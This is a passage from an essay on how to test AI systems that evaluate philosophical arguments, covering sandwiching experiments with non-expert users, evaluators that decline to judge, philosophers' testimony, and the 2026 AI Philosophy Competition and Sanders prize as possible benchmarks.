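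In philosophy, first-year students could rate some of the new critiques alone and others after questioning the evaluator about them. Suppose their ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.40 without help and 0.70 with it, while the evaluator's own ratings correlate at 0.72. The students would then have done slightly better by copying the evaluator's scores than by questioning it. To show that people can supervise such a system, a demonstration needs the students and the evaluator together to do better than the evaluator alone. A good way to test this is to give the students some deliberately wrong assessments, such as one that praises the critique about full justification, and count how many they reject.

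Early results on other subjects were encouraging, but more recent ones are less so. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did better on difficult multiple-choice questions than either the people or the model alone. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues reported two studies on confirmation bias in which participants knew that a system was usually but not always right. The methods they tested gave no overall advantage. In one study, seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the system was wrong. In the other, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from studies with more encouraging results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as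 models improve.

Nobody seems to have published a sandwiching experiment that uses philosophers' ratings of arguments, and the best time for one may soon pass. The method needs experts who are clearly better than the system. Once LMCA saturates, when an expert and the best evaluator disagree, researchers may no longer be able to tell which is wrong. They could still run the experiment on older or smaller models, but they would learn less about the systems people want to use.

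The method would be more informative if it varied the gap in ability between the evaluator and the people using it. Schoolchildren, undergraduates and graduate students could all use the same evaluator on the same critiques. If all three groups judged the critiques nearly as well as experts and rejected most of the deliberately wrong assessments, it would be more plausible that experts could supervise a system somewhat better than themselves. If the schoolchildren simply accepted all of the evaluator's assessments, that would suggest experts might do the same with a system far better than themselves.

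The evaluator should also be able to decline to judge a critique, because an evaluator that is equally confident everywhere gives users no warning when they use it beyond the cases anyone has checked. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai notes that people sometimes notice when a question is unlike any they have dealt with, and feel confused where a machine-learning system would confidently apply its existing training. Researchers who exclude a branch of philosophy from training could also check whether the evaluator declines more often in that branch, especially on the critiques it would have misjudged.

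### What skeptics have been offered so far

Skeptics currently hear a lot of testimony. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill credited ChatGPT Pro with an enormous boost to his work in formal philosophy, according to the published summary. He has been developing a theory on which variety is valuable in itself, so that replicas of the same kind of life add less and less value. ChatGPT helped him formalise mathematical parts of the theory that would have been beyond his training. This is believable, and other people can check the mathematics. But a system that can formalise a theory may still be unable to tell whether the theory is any good.

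Philosophers have also given conflicting testimony. In *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), Daily Nous quoted the philosopher Rebecca Lowe on OpenAI's o1 model. Earlier that year, Ye, Moore and colleagues reported in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) that the 21 professional philosophers they interviewed did not find language models useful, partly because the models lacked memory, beliefs and consistency. Newer models have replaced the ones in both reports. Strohmaier, who works in philosophy and computer science, now expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

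These people may all be describing their experience accurately, but they chose their own questions, and nobody counted how often the systems failed. The 16 philosophers whose opinions of AI didn't match the scores they gave are another reason to discount testimony, whether enthusiastic or dismissive.

A published article is better evidence than an opinion, but it can also mislead. Philosophy & Public Affairs knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein compares his role to that of a doctoral student's heavy-handed supervisor. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. According to Daily Nous, the journal later decided to prohibit AI-authored content. The article shows that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close supervision, but Goldstein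 and the journal did the evaluating.

The most systematic effort so far is the AI Philosophy Competition, organized by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell. It aims to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three essays, which had to be primarily AI-generated, with a report on how they produced each one. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers, so a skeptic can't easily dismiss them as AI enthusiasts.

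The competition tests writing much more than evaluating. An entrant may have generated 200 essays and submitted the best three, so success may depend partly on whoever chose them. The judges also know that every essay is mostly by AI, and the competition includes no human essays for comparison. An excellent winner would show that AI systems can produce excellent philosophy with some human guidance, but not that they can recognise it. If a winner's report on methods said that a model had chosen among hundreds of drafts, the judges could read some of the rejected drafts to see whether the model had chosen well.

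A new prize will allow a loose comparison between philosophy essays written with and without AI. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026) describes a one-time award for essays in philosophy of mind that may use AI, offered beside the foundation's traditional prize, which doesn't allow it. Each is worth $20,000, and authors must remove anything that reveals whether they used AI or which model. Anyone who knows which prize an essay was entered for will still know whether AI was allowed. Authors decide whether their own essay counts as AI-assisted, and the organizers rely on their honesty. Two winning essays would also be very weak evidence about the average quality of either group.

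Some philosophers may already be relying on AI evaluators that nobody has tested. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes an author who came to believe that a language model had written one of the referee reports on their paper. AI detectors also flagged the report, though the author admits that they aren't very reliable. If the suspicion is right, a system that hadn't passed any of the tests above influenced the journal's decision on the paper.

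The competition could still be used to test evaluators with little extra work before its results come out. With the entrants' permission, developers could run frozen evaluators on all the entries and have someone outside the project hold the scores until the judges announce their decisions. The essays are new, the developers didn't choose the judges, and nobody yet knows the right answers. The judges' individual scores would be much more useful than the list of winners, because they would show how closely the judges agree and let developers compare the evaluators with a left-out judge.
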